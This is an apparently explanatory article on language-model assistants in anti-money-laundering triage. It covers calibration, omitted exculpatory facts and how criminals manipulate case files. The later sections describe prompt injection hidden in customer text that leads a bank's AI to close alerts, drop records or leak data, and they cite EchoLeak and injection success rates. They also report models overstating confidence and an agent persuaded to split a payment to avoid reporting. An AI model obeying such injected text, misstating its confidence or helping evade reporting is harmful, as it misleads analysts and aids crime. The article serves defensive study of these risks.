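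Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts on a scale from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 3.52 and efficiency 3.06. The paper divides these ratings by five to get 70% and 61%, and its conclusion presents the efficiency rating as a time saving of around 61%. That figure comes from the investigators' opinions, not from timed work. By the same conversion, the lowest possible rating of 1 would count as a time saving of 20%.

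Six experienced investigators rated the drafts moderately useful. The paper does not report how many statements in the drafts were unsupported. It also had no comparison group, so the ratings don't show whether investigators work faster or better with the drafts. The developers also had an AI grader compare the drafts with investigators' reports, but that method itself needs testing.

The agents in this system attach confidence scores to their findings, but the paper has no data on whether the scores are right. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) reviewed 18 publications on language models in fraud detection and investigation, including the one on this system, and found no evidence on calibration in any of them.

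### Checking confidence against outcomes

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often its predictions come true. Of the cases that a system rates as 70% likely, about 70% should prove true. One can check this with a reliability table, which groups the system's past predictions by stated confidence and counts how many in each group came true.

A recent model overestimated how many unsolved mathematics problems it could solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved problems that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the question was faulty. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87.

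| Stated probability | Number of problems | Average stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

For a well-calibrated model, the last two columns would roughly match. Here the model predicted it would solve 61.7% of the problems on average, but it solved 10.3%. The last row contains only one problem, so it provides almost no evidence.

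The Brier score condenses such a comparison into one number. For each prediction, one takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the prediction came true or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is an average in which a 90% prediction counts as 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score most. A perfect score is zero. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and the model did worse, at 0.351.

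The way Khaitan and colleagues chose the problems probably widened the gap. A model that selects problems it rates itself likely to solve also selects those for which that rating is too high. A bank does something similar when it looks only at the alerts its software ranks highly.

A good Brier score can also mislead a bank. If 5% of alerts involve real crime, a system that gives every alert a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores about 0.05. But it doesn't help the analyst decide which alerts to read first, so the bank has to check the ranking as well. The mathematics model did better on ranking. About 71% of the time, a problem it solved had received a higher probability than one it failed to solve. Scores like these can help sort a queue, but a case summary shouldn't present them as probabilities. *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (2026) draws the same distinction for financial decisions,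 some of which depend only on the order of the scores and others on their size.

### A percentile is not a probability

The second money-mule narrative describes its case as "very high risk (99.44 percentile)". The percentile means that 99.44% of the customers in the ranking have a lower score. The probability that the customer is a mule also depends on how many customers are mules and how many of those mules score near the top.

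Suppose a bank scores 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are mules. Above the 99.44th percentile are 0.56% of the customers, or 5,600 people. If 600 of the mules are among them, the chance that a flagged customer is a mule is

600 ÷ 5,600 ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

Of the 5,600 people flagged by the score, 5,000 are innocent. The score is still valuable, because these people are about a hundred times more likely to be money mules than a customer chosen at random, whose chance is only 0.1%. But if the bank's AI writes "very high risk" in all 5,600 summaries, readers will suspect the innocent people too.

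If the invented student scored just above the 99.44th percentile at this bank, even 11% would probably be too high, because it is the average for everyone above that line and the student would be near the bottom of the group. An accurate summary would state that about one in nine customers with scores above the line is a mule, that the student is close to the line, and that the score does not take account of messages, such as the one about the villa.

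The same percentile can mean something quite different at another bank. The system that Zhang and colleagues describe scored 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts confirmed 89 of every 100 they reviewed from the top of the list. If the percentile refers to one week's cases, 112 to 168 of them would rank above the 99.44th percentile. A customer at that point would be just outside the top 100, so "very high risk" might be fair. The prompt also included the customer's probability score, which the bank had adjusted to match real outcomes, but the narrative includes only the percentile.

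An alert by itself shows even less. In Abolfadl's simulation, the most economical alert threshold was a score of about 0.0004. If that score is a fair estimate of probability, a payment at the threshold has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being criminal. Reviewing such a payment can still make sense, because a missed crime costs much more than a review, but describing the customer as a likely criminal would be wrong.

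### Can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

Engineers can adjust a scoring model's output until it matches past outcomes, but when a language model writes that it is "90% confident", it generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of several models and found well-calibrated information about whether an answer was right. The signal behind the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to this information.

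In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered test of 11 models from 2025 and earlier. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were often too cautious on easy questions and far too confident on hard ones. In one test, they estimated a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age. They put their chance of being within a year of the right answer at 34.2%, but were that close only 9.6% of the time. If the pattern holds for case files, stated confidence will be least reliable on difficult alerts, where an analyst would most like to use it.

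Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses among four answers and states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). Five models did worse than such a guesser, and the worst, at 0.367, was one of Google's most recent. A bank therefore cannot assume that updating its model will improve calibration.

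Small models are a particular concern because a bank may choose one to keep case files on its own computers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

A good average can also hide a bad result for one type of case. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), one model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points in Portuguese. On requests about dates and times, the difference was 31.2 points. An assistant with a good record on card fraud could likewise be far off on laundering alerts, so a bank should make a separate reliability table for each type of alert.

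None of these studies used bank alerts. They give a bank good reason not to rely on a confidence level written by a language model, but they cannot show how wrong the bank's own assistant is.

### Why fluent wording misleads

Readers can reasonably assume that a colleague who writes a clear and detailed account of a case has studied it, but they can't assume the same of a language model just because it writes fluently.

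*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested narratives that a language model had written from SHAP values, as in the money-mule system, but to explain forecasts of a household's electricity use. Over 2,730 judgments on five tasks, the narratives made judges more confident but did not improve their accuracy on any task. A control experiment traced the added confidence to the presence of text, whatever its content. On one task the inputs were abnormal and the forecasts unreliable, and judges who had a narrative appeared less likely to notice.

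The judges in this study were language models standing in for human readers, so the results only hint at how analysts would react. Still, they give reason for caution about the analyst feedback in Zhang and colleagues, who reported that the narratives reduced the mental effort of triage. Less effort is welcome if the narrative is right, but if it's wrong, the analyst may have skipped the work that would have exposed the mistake.

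Cautious phrases don't solve the problem. "The nine payments could indicate mule activity" is true of the invented student and of anyone else who collects money for a group holiday. Almost no evidence could prove the sentence wrong, so it adds suspicion without giving the analyst a claim to check. "Nine people paid in $500 each within five days" is more useful, and so is a measured rate of mules among similar customers.

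### Figures and source links

Ordinary code should calculate every figure in a summary. In the student's case, the code would count the payments, add them up and find the first and last dates. The language model would then copy the results into its sentences, and the software can check each figure again in case the model changed one.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) combines such checks with source links, which point from a statement to the record it is based on. The system gives the model a set of labelled records and requires it to cite them. Software then checks that the cited records exist and that the amounts and dates match, and it returns any faulty draft to the model for correction. On synthetic data, the numerical error rate was 0.11 for a language model without this system and 0.03 for the full system.

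In the full system, 98% of the source links pointed to a record that existed, but only 88% of the sentences had a link to a record that contained the names and figures in the sentence. In the other 12%, an analyst would see a source link, and perhaps be reassured by it, although the record did not support the sentence. In a summary of ten sentences, the chance of at least one such failure would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%, if the failures were independent. They probably cluster in difficult cases, which would make the share of affected summaries smaller.

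Even 88% is generous, because matching names and figures is a low standard. Suppose the AI writes that the student "forwarded $4,500 to conceal its origin" and links this to the transfer. The sentence could pass because the record exists and the amount is right, even though the record contains nothing about concealment. The analyst has to open the link and check whether the record supports the whole sentence. That takes time, and links don't reveal facts the summary left out.

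Torres and colleagues also tested whether the model's reasoning depended on the records it linked to. They removed an important record, ran the model again, and checked whether it stopped citing the record and changed its reasoning accordingly. The full system scored 0.76 on this test, and a version without the extra checks scored 0.57. A bank can run the same test on the student's file by removing the transfer. If the AI still writes about a foreign company, it did not get that statement from the transfer.

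The source link for a claim about a customer should also lead to a bank record, and the AI should present a SHAP value only as an explanation of the score. *SCAFDS* (2026) proposes a SAR generator that deletes any statement not supported by a sufficiently large SHAP value. This would stop the AI from citing features that hardly affected the score. It could still let through the sentence about the 32-year-old customer, because the feature it cites may well have raised the score.

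### Separate fields for fact and inference

An AI writing a summary in continuous prose can easily go from describing a payment to suggesting a motive within one sentence. A form with separate fields for facts and inferences is safer. In the student's case, the AI would list the nine payments, the transfer and their dates in the facts field, each with a source link. In the inferences field, it would note that the pattern fits both a money mule and a group purchase. Torres and colleagues likewise require the model to list supporting evidence separately from contradictory or missing evidence.

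The AI can still put a sentence in the wrong field of the form. "The student acted for others" looks like a fact, and it may be true in the harmless sense that friends had asked the student to book the villa. Software can reject a factual statement that has no source link, but a person still has to judge whether the wording goes beyond the record. The form makes this easier by keeping factual statements short. It also makes the summary less pleasant to read, and analysts may have to rewrite the summary before they can use it in a SAR.

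### Confidence from measured outcomes

The language model should not choose the confidence level. Software can instead look up the customer's score in a table of past outcomes and insert a sentence such as "of 200 past alerts with similar scores, 22 involved a confirmed mule". That is a rate of 11%, but with only 200 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 15%. Giving the analyst both counts shows how much evidence there is for the rate.

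Such a table is only as reliable as the outcomes in it, and banks mostly learn the outcomes of cases that somebody reviewed. The calibration data from Zhang and colleagues look good for scores of 0.8 and above, where the average gap was 2.1 percentage points. But the data come from reviewed cases, and too few of those had lower scores to show much about calibration there. In Abolfadl's simulation, where the true criminals are known, only 14.5% of criminal payments received a confirmed label. A real bank cannot calculate that figure, but it can get closer to it by having analysts review a random sample of customers with low scores. This takes time and will mostly turn up innocent people.

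The bank also has to repeat the measurement after technical changes that seem trivial. When Abolfadl converted a scoring model to another file format, the average score changed by less than one part in ten million, but the number of alerts rose by 12%. Many scores were so close to the threshold that a rounding difference pushed them over it.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) found that reducing the calibration error in a model's confidence scores did not necessarily improve the decisions that people or software would make with them. The paper recommends correcting, validating and auditing the scores before anyone relies on them.

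### Permission to answer "insufficient evidence"

If the form only offers "escalate" and "close", the AI has to pick one even when the file doesn't justify either. The bank should add "insufficient evidence" as a permitted answer, with a field for what is missing. It should also remove assumptions from the prompt. "Explain why this customer is high risk" assumes that the customer is high risk, which is false in the student's case, and language models handle questions with false premises badly. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) split answers into separate claims and estimated the confidence of each. This method made confidence more accurate on ordinary factual questions but failed on questions with a false premise. A neutral prompt would ask what the records show and what they leave open.

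Allowing a model to answer "insufficient evidence" may not be enough. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, which should have led the models to decline more questions. The models' confidence remained about as informative as before, but they didn't act on it and kept answering when they should have abstained. So a bank should also use ordinary software to enforce abstention. For example, if the file does not record the purpose of a large transfer, the software can set the result to "insufficient evidence" regardless of what the model wrote.

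If the rule is too strict, the AI returns nearly every alert to the analyst and saves no time. The bank can adjust the rule by checking how often the missing record would have changed the outcome. In the invented case, suppose the message about the villa has not yet reached the file. The AI has nine payments, one transfer and no stated purpose, so it should output "insufficient evidence: purpose of the $4,500 transfer unknown". The analyst can then search the student's messages or, where the law allows, ask what the money is for.

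## Why might a summary leave out facts that clear the customer?

A source link lets an analyst check a sentence in a summary but doesn't show what the summary left out. Suppose the AI summarises the invented student's case like this: "Nine people each paid in $500 within five days. The student then sent $4,500 to a company abroad." Both sentences are true and the bank's records support them, but the summary is misleading because it leaves out the message about the holiday villa.

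A fact missing from a summary counts as an omission if it was in the case file, or the bank could have found it in its own records, and it could change what a careful analyst does next. Every summary leaves things out, so the last condition excludes facts the analyst doesn't need, such as the student getting paper statements. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* applies a similar test to hospital discharge instructions, counting missing information only if the patient needed it for safe and effective care.

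### What one message changes

In the earlier example of an invented bank, 5,600 customers scored above a certain line and 600 of them were mules, or about 11%. Suppose half of the innocent customers' files contain a message about a shared purchase, but only 2% of the mules' files do. That makes 2,500 innocent files and 12 mule files with such a message. The chance that a customer with one is a mule is

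12 ÷ 2,512 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%.

At one in nine, an analyst could reasonably hold the student's payment and escalate the alert. At one in 200, it makes more sense to check that the foreign company rents out villas, then release the money and close the alert. The 50% and 2% are made up, and the result holds only if mules rarely forge such messages. But an analyst who never sees the message can't make the adjustment.

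### Where the fact gets lost

The bank's search may miss the customer's message about travel plans, in which case the language model cannot include it. The model may also receive the message and leave it out. Or the summary may mention the message where it does little good, for example by ending a long paragraph of red flags with "the customer also refers to travel plans".

The bank should log which records each search returns, so that it can tell why an analyst missed a message that clears the customer. If the message isn't in the log, the search didn't find it, and a better prompt won't help. If it is in the log but not in the summary, the model left it out, and a wider search won't help. If it is in both and the analyst still missed it, the layout is probably the problem.

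### How common are omissions?

The best counts of what AI summaries leave out come from medicine, where language models summarise long patient records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on 147 AI summaries and reported missing information more often than invented information. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report the totals in *OmitEHR* as 46 omissions and 5 inventions.

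Other studies found a smaller difference between omissions and inventions. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 emergency visits. Lin and colleagues report that 47% of GPT-4's summaries had omissions and 42% had inventions. The average error had a low potential for harm. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a count of 12,999 sentences in which the omission rate was 3.45% and the invention rate was 1.47%.

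Physicians who give general feedback probably miss many omissions. Lin and colleagues searched for them systematically. They used a model trained on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a record a doctor would include in a summary, and their software then listed the important sentences that an AI summary had left out. Two doctors reviewed ten such sentences for each of 25 summaries, and at least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten. Requiring only one doctor to agree is a generous standard, and each sentence came with an AI-written note on its context, which may have made it seem more important.

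These studies make it very likely that summaries of bank files omit facts too, because the task is much the same. They don't show that the omissions would hurt the customer. A missing allergy is dangerous, but it isn't evidence for or against anyone. In a criminal case, an omission can favor either side. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that omissions by a police AI tool could make a weak case look strong or a strong one look weak.

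### Prompts that ask only for red flags

In the money-mule system that Zhang and colleagues describe, the language model receives ten features, which can include facts that made the customer look less like a mule. But its output form has fields only for red flags, the reasons for them and the supporting evidence, so there is no field for facts in the customer's favour.

The researchers rated the narratives for completeness, but mainly on whether they covered the unusually high values an analyst would expect to see. A narrative could therefore get full marks without including any facts that clear the customer. The model the bank chose scored 2.90 out of 5 for completeness, while a rejected one scored 3.30.

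In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) measured whether summaries omit more of the points that favour one side. They had two language models summarise 200 Swiss court rulings, half of them criminal, either with no assigned role or in a role such as judge or prosecutor. Other models then listed the facts and legal arguments in each ruling, labelled those that favoured the defence, and checked which of the listed points each summary included. For the criminal cases, the table shows the share of favourable points included minus the share of unfavourable ones, in percentage points. Each cell has two figures because two models did the labelling and checking.

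| Role given to the model | Facts | Court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4.7, +4.8 | −4.4, −6.1 |
| Judge | +2.6, +3.0 | −7.1, −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1, +1.9 | −9.3, −10.5 |
| Defence attorney | +1.2, +4.1 | −2.5, −3.6 |

The differences for facts are small and vary a lot between combinations of models. The prosecutor's summaries were close to balanced on facts but left out more of the reasoning that helped the defence, even though the prompt included an instruction to consider both incriminating and exculpatory facts. This suggests that the role has some effect that an instruction to be balanced doesn't fully remove.

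In a court ruling, unlike a bank's case file, a judge has already weighed both sides and settled the facts. A prompt that asks only for red flags is also more one-sided than the prosecutor's prompt. Both differences suggest the gap could be larger in a bank, but neither Cho and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured that.

### Searches limited to the alert window

Torres and colleagues filter records by customer and by the time window of the alert before ranking them by relevance. This keeps the prompt short and limits how much private information the model receives. But people usually make plans before they pay for them. If the student's group agreed on the villa in March and paid in April, a search limited to April excludes the message before the relevance ranking. The system can recommend a wider window as a next step, but this helps only if the model detects that something may be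 missing.

The wording of the search also matters. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) had a model check factual claims using prompts slanted in different directions. About half of the documents it retrieved changed with the slant, but the verdicts shifted by only 0 to 4%. That small shift is less reassuring for the student than for public claims, because a public fact probably appears in many documents, while the student's explanation may exist in only one message.

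### Long files

The criminal rulings in the study by Cho and colleagues averaged 2,940 words, and one model's summaries averaged 255 when it was not assigned a role, a cut of more than 90%. A bank file may mention the suspicious payments in the transaction list, the alert and an analyst's note, but give the innocent explanation only once. A model that treats repetition as a sign of importance will keep the payments and may leave out the explanation.

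A fact's position in the text can also affect whether a summary includes it. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), models do worse with information in the middle of a text when the text takes up no more than about half of the maximum they can read. With longer texts, they do better on information near the end. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites research in which summaries of tweets from different dialect groups could favour whichever group came first.

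The effect may be small in practice. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) scored how similar summaries were to each part of their source. The average scores were 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the effect differs between models and cites evidence that it becomes marginal in realistic search systems. A bank can easily test for the effect by moving the villa message to different places in the file and counting how often the summary includes it.

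### Learning from filed reports

Early software for drafting suspicious activity reports (SARs) analysed past filings to standardise the language, according to Nie and colleagues. A language model trained on past SARs would learn from their content as well as their style. A SAR explains why the bank was suspicious, and banks usually don't file one when an analyst finds a convincing innocent explanation. The model's training data would therefore include few cases in which a fact like the villa booking cleared a customer.

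Jeong and Lee (2026) similarly argue in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* that models accept the prosecution's story because criminal judgments describe the facts from its side. Their results only partly support this. When simply asked for a verdict, a small model wrongly convicted 30% of the innocent defendants but acquitted 70% of the guilty ones, which does not suggest a bias towards guilt. The wrongful conviction rate rose to 53% when the model had to break each case into the elements of a crime and reason through them in three steps. A bank form built around the elements of suspicion could have the same effect, whatever data the model learned from.

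Adding invented innocent cases to the training data may not help much either. A model trained that way wrongly convicted 83% of the defendants in a set of real acquittals from South Korean courts. Jeong and Lee suspect it had learned to recognise artificial signs of innocence.

A bank that copied Lin and colleagues' method would need to be careful for the same reason. If its software learned which facts matter from filed SARs, it would flag missing incriminating facts but overlook missing exculpatory ones. Notes on closed alerts would be better training material because analysts had to explain in them why the activity was innocent.

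### Measuring the gap

A bank can measure one-sided omission with seeded cases, which are test cases with known facts planted in them. Suppose the files contain 20 incriminating and 20 exculpatory facts, and the summaries keep 18 of the first and 11 of the second:

18 ÷ 20 − 11 ÷ 20 = 90% − 55% = 35 percentage points.

This difference is the fact-recall gap. Cho and colleagues' measure uses the same kind of subtraction. Their largest gap in criminal cases was about 10 points, so the 35-point gap here is an illustration rather than a forecast.

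Twenty facts of each kind are too few to measure the difference precisely. If the model keeps or drops each fact independently, the 95% range around the 35-point difference runs from about 10 to 60 points. With 200 facts of each kind and the same rates, the range narrows to about 27 to 43 points.

The bank should report the retention rates for incriminating and exculpatory facts as well as the gap between them, because a summary that keeps only 5 of 20 facts on each side has a gap of zero but is useless. The planted facts on the two sides also need to match in length, position and type of record. If all the incriminating facts are in the transaction list and all the exculpatory ones are in old messages, the test may only show that the model leaves out facts from old messages.

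The bank can use the search log to tell whether the search or the model left out a fact. If the search returned 14 of the 20 exculpatory facts and the summaries kept 11, the search missed six and the model dropped three, so the bank should fix the search first.

### Changing the evidence to test the conclusion

In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres and colleagues test whether an AI's conclusion depends on the evidence it cites. They used synthetic alerts, some modelled on data from the bank Spar Nord.

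In one test, the system looks for a small, plausible change that should reverse its recommendation, such as removing one suspicious chain of payments. A separate rules engine or scoring model checks whether the change matters, and the language model then runs again on the altered case. The full system found a valid change for 58% of alerts, compared with 41% for a version that only retrieved evidence and 28% for a language model without retrieval.

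The other test, described earlier, removes a record that the model cited. The full system scored 0.76, well above the 0.39 for the model without retrieval, but it still often failed to respond properly when the record was removed.

The paper doesn't name the language models, and it refers to a missing section on the test procedure. It describes a test of whether irrelevant changes affect the decision but gives no result. A more basic limit for detecting omissions is that the removal test only covers records the model cited, so it would never remove the villa message if the model ignored it.

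A bank can adapt the method by choosing for itself which record to test. It would run the student's file with and without the villa message. If the AI recommends closing the alert with the message and answers "insufficient evidence" without it, the message influenced the result. If it recommends escalation both times, the message made no difference. The bank should also try replacing the villa message with one about a birthday. If the AI still recommends closing the alert, it is probably reacting to friendly messages in general, not to the explanation.

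In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) try to detect omissions in a finished summary. They replace one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and calculate how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. The probability should drop more if the summary includes the fact. They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without. The best version gave the summary without the fact a higher omission score about 82% of the time. After they corrected a simpler version for the effect of rewording, the figure was only 59 to 62%, compared with 50% for chance. For now, counting planted facts is slower but more reliable.

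### What a wrong suspicion costs the customer

A held payment may be the mildest harm. If the hypothetical student's $4,500 reaches the villa company after its deadline, the group could lose the booking. If the bank restricts the whole account, the student can't pay rent from it. If the bank closes the account, the student has to find another one, perhaps without learning why it was closed.

British banks can also record a suspected mule with Cifas, a fraud-prevention body whose members share such records. A fraud marker can last six years and lead other banks to refuse the customer an account. To record one, a bank needs evidence strong enough to report the customer to the police with confidence, which is much more than suspicion. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, has ordered banks to remove markers that didn't meet this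 standard. Often nobody disputes that stolen money reached the account, and the case depends on whether the customer knew it was stolen. A summary without the customer's messages omits most of the evidence on that question.

Michigan's unemployment agency made false accusations on a much larger scale. From 2013 to 2015, its software accused people of benefit fraud and could treat an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for an accusation. The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found no fraud in about 93% of them. By then the state had taken wages and tax refunds from some of the accused. The case is a well-documented example of a system treating missing information as evidence of guilt, though it didn't involve a bank or a language model.

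### Isn't suspicion enough?

A compliance officer might object that a SAR requires only suspicion, not proof, and that the police can look into innocent explanations themselves. If every summary had to argue the customer's side, analysts would waste time on excuses and might talk themselves out of reports they should file.

This is a fair description of the report itself, which doesn't have to include a defence. But triage comes before filing, and its purpose is to find out whether the facts support the suspicion. The US regulation on SARs supports this, since one of its grounds for reporting an unusual transaction is that the bank has examined the available facts, including the possible purpose, and knows of no reasonable explanation. An analyst who hasn't seen the message about the villa can't properly judge whether that ground applies.

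The bank also uses the summary to decide whether to hold the payment or close the account, and suspicion alone may not justify either. Even if the bank files a report, mentioning the villa would save an investigator from discovering it again.

### A required section for innocent explanations

The summary form should have a section for innocent explanations beside the red flags, and just as prominent, so that the AI can't bury them in the last sentence. Each explanation needs a source link and a note on what would confirm it, such as a booking receipt. The form must let the AI write "none found", or it may invent something to fill the space. Ordinary software should add which records and dates the search covered, so that an analyst who reads "none found in April's messages" knows to look at March.

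Torres and colleagues don't report how often their list of contradictory or missing evidence included the facts it should have, so a bank has to measure the fact-recall gap itself, with and without the list.

### A second search for contrary evidence

Before the bank escalates an alert or holds a payment, its software should run a second search for legitimate reasons behind the activity. This search should include records from well before the alert window and cover messages, payment references and notes on earlier closed alerts. It exposes more private records to the model, mostly those of innocent people, so the usual access limits must still apply.

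The bank could also have a second AI agent argue for the customer. Jeong and Lee tested an agent that raised defence arguments at each step of a model's reasoning. Wrongful convictions fell from 53.21% to 10.71%, but wrongful acquittals rose from 3.93% to 33.93%. They found that the agent made verdicts "fairer rather than sharper", because it mostly made the model less likely to convict. No bank could accept missing a third of its mules, so the agent should list facts for the analyst without influencing the recommendation.

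Asking another AI whether a summary is missing anything works badly. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a model accepted a summary of a Korean ruling that had the right outcome but left out essential reasoning. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested the problem more thoroughly in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They gave AI judges pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. The judges scored the faulty note lower in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

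The check worked better when the AI first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. The version that found the most omissions caught 36.9% of the notes that had them and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. If 200 of a bank's 1,000 summaries had omissions, a check with those rates would catch about 74, miss about 126 and raise about 50 false alarms. Such a check is worth adding, but it can't replace the second search.

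### The same check before closing an alert

A one-sided summary can also help a criminal. If the AI recommends closing the alert on the student, the summary might describe the villa and leave out that three other customers under investigation paid the same company. Before closing an alert, the bank should reverse the check by requiring a section on the remaining red flags and searching again for incriminating facts. If alerts close automatically, nobody reads the summary first, so ordinary software has to block the closure while any of those facts is unexplained.

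## How can criminals shape what the AI reads?

The message about the holiday villa has been genuine so far, but a money mule could write the same one. The people under investigation and those they deal with produce much of a case file. Customers write the emails and chat messages, and whoever sends a payment fills in its reference, the short line of text attached to it. The company abroad issues the invoice and runs the website that an analyst would look up. The bank's own records, such as balances and login times, are harder to fake, though customers still decide which payments to make.

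Criminals can shape what the AI reads in five ways. They can design transactions to avoid being flagged, supply a false story or forged document, use prompt injection, flood the bank with alerts, or corrupt the outcome labels (records of how past cases ended) that models learn from. Only prompt injection is new with language models, but AI can make some of the other four easier to carry out.

### Transactions that look ordinary

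A criminal who controls some accounts can avoid an alert by choosing the size, timing and route of payments so that the scoring model gives them a low score. The language model then never receives a case to summarise. Criminals evaded fixed rules in the same way long before AI, by keeping cash deposits just under $10,000.

AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, forecasts in its *Money laundering update 2026* (2026) that AI will make laundering more efficient, including by creating transaction patterns that mimic those of legitimate customers. Finance Magnates' *AUSTRAC Names AI and Virtual Assets as New Laundering Layer* points out that the agency did not estimate how much laundering already involves AI.

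A criminal might even get an AI agent to shape what the bank's AI reads. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 31 simulated financial workflows and tried to make AI agents break the rules in them. In one, they persuaded an agent that reviewed international transfers to split a large payment into smaller ones, which avoided a reporting requirement. They wrote to the agent directly, so the result is better evidence about dishonest users than about text hidden in a case file.

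A mule can shape account activity by spreading nine payments over two months instead of collecting them in five days. This attracts less attention, but the stolen money then sits for weeks in an account that a bank could freeze. A bank can look for shaped activity by having analysts review a random sample of customers with low scores, which it needs anyway to check calibration.

### False stories and forged documents

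A criminal can shape what the AI reads by controlling just a message or a document. The AI may read it accurately and still get the case wrong because it treats a forgery as evidence of innocence. Source links don't expose the forgery. If the summary says an invoice lists a villa rental for $4,500, the link leads to a forged invoice that lists one.

AUSTRAC reports that criminals increasingly use AI to produce fake documents and identities. *AUSTRAC Names AI and Crypto as New Laundering Layers* (Chmiel, 2026), an account of the agency's companion updates, says that sanctioned states use AI to falsify trade documents. This is good evidence that forgery is a current problem, but neither source shows how often forged documents have misled a bank's AI.

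Forgery also changes the earlier calculation about the villa message, in which 2,500 innocent customers but only 2% of the 600 mules had one. The table shows how the result changes as more mules forge the message.

| Share of mules with a message | Mules with a message | Innocent customers with a message | Chance that a customer with a message is a mule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 2,500 | 0.5% |
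| 20% | 120 | 2,500 | 4.6% |
| 50% | 300 | 2,500 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 540 | 2,500 | 17.8% |

At 50%, the message has no value as evidence, because 10.7% is also the share of mules among all 5,600 customers in that example. Above 50%, having a message counts slightly against the customer. A bank therefore can't permanently fix how much weight to give an innocent explanation, because the right weight depends on how many criminals have learned to supply one.

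The required section on innocent explanations and the second search for them both make it more likely that the analyst will see a money mule's forged invoice in a prominent position. The bank should keep both controls but have the AI label each explanation as "customer's claim" or "independently confirmed".

### Instructions hidden in the file

To carry out a prompt injection, a criminal must control some text that the AI will read, such as an email or a document. If the AI obeys instructions in that text, it might recommend closing the alert, leave a record out of the summary, or disclose something from another file. An injection changes the task the AI carries out, unlike a forged invoice, which gives the AI false information about the student. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, lists report summaries and the reading of identity documents among the targets of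 prompt injection.

No bank appears to have published a case in which prompt injection changed the outcome of an alert. The public incidents involve other products. In February 2023, a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to disclose its confidential instructions. In June 2025, the company Aim Security announced that it had found a more serious flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email from a stranger could make the assistant send out data from the recipient's files without the recipient clicking on anything. A paper cited in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) calls EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of this kind in a production system. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

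A bank's case assistant could be vulnerable to an attack like EchoLeak because it reads text from strangers, has access to confidential records, and may be able to send information out. The earlier Copilot error, in which the software ignored confidentiality labels, did not require an attacker. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes tests of similar attacks on a simulated banking agent, aimed at the personal data the agent sees while it works.

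### How often do injections succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition that tested 13 models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

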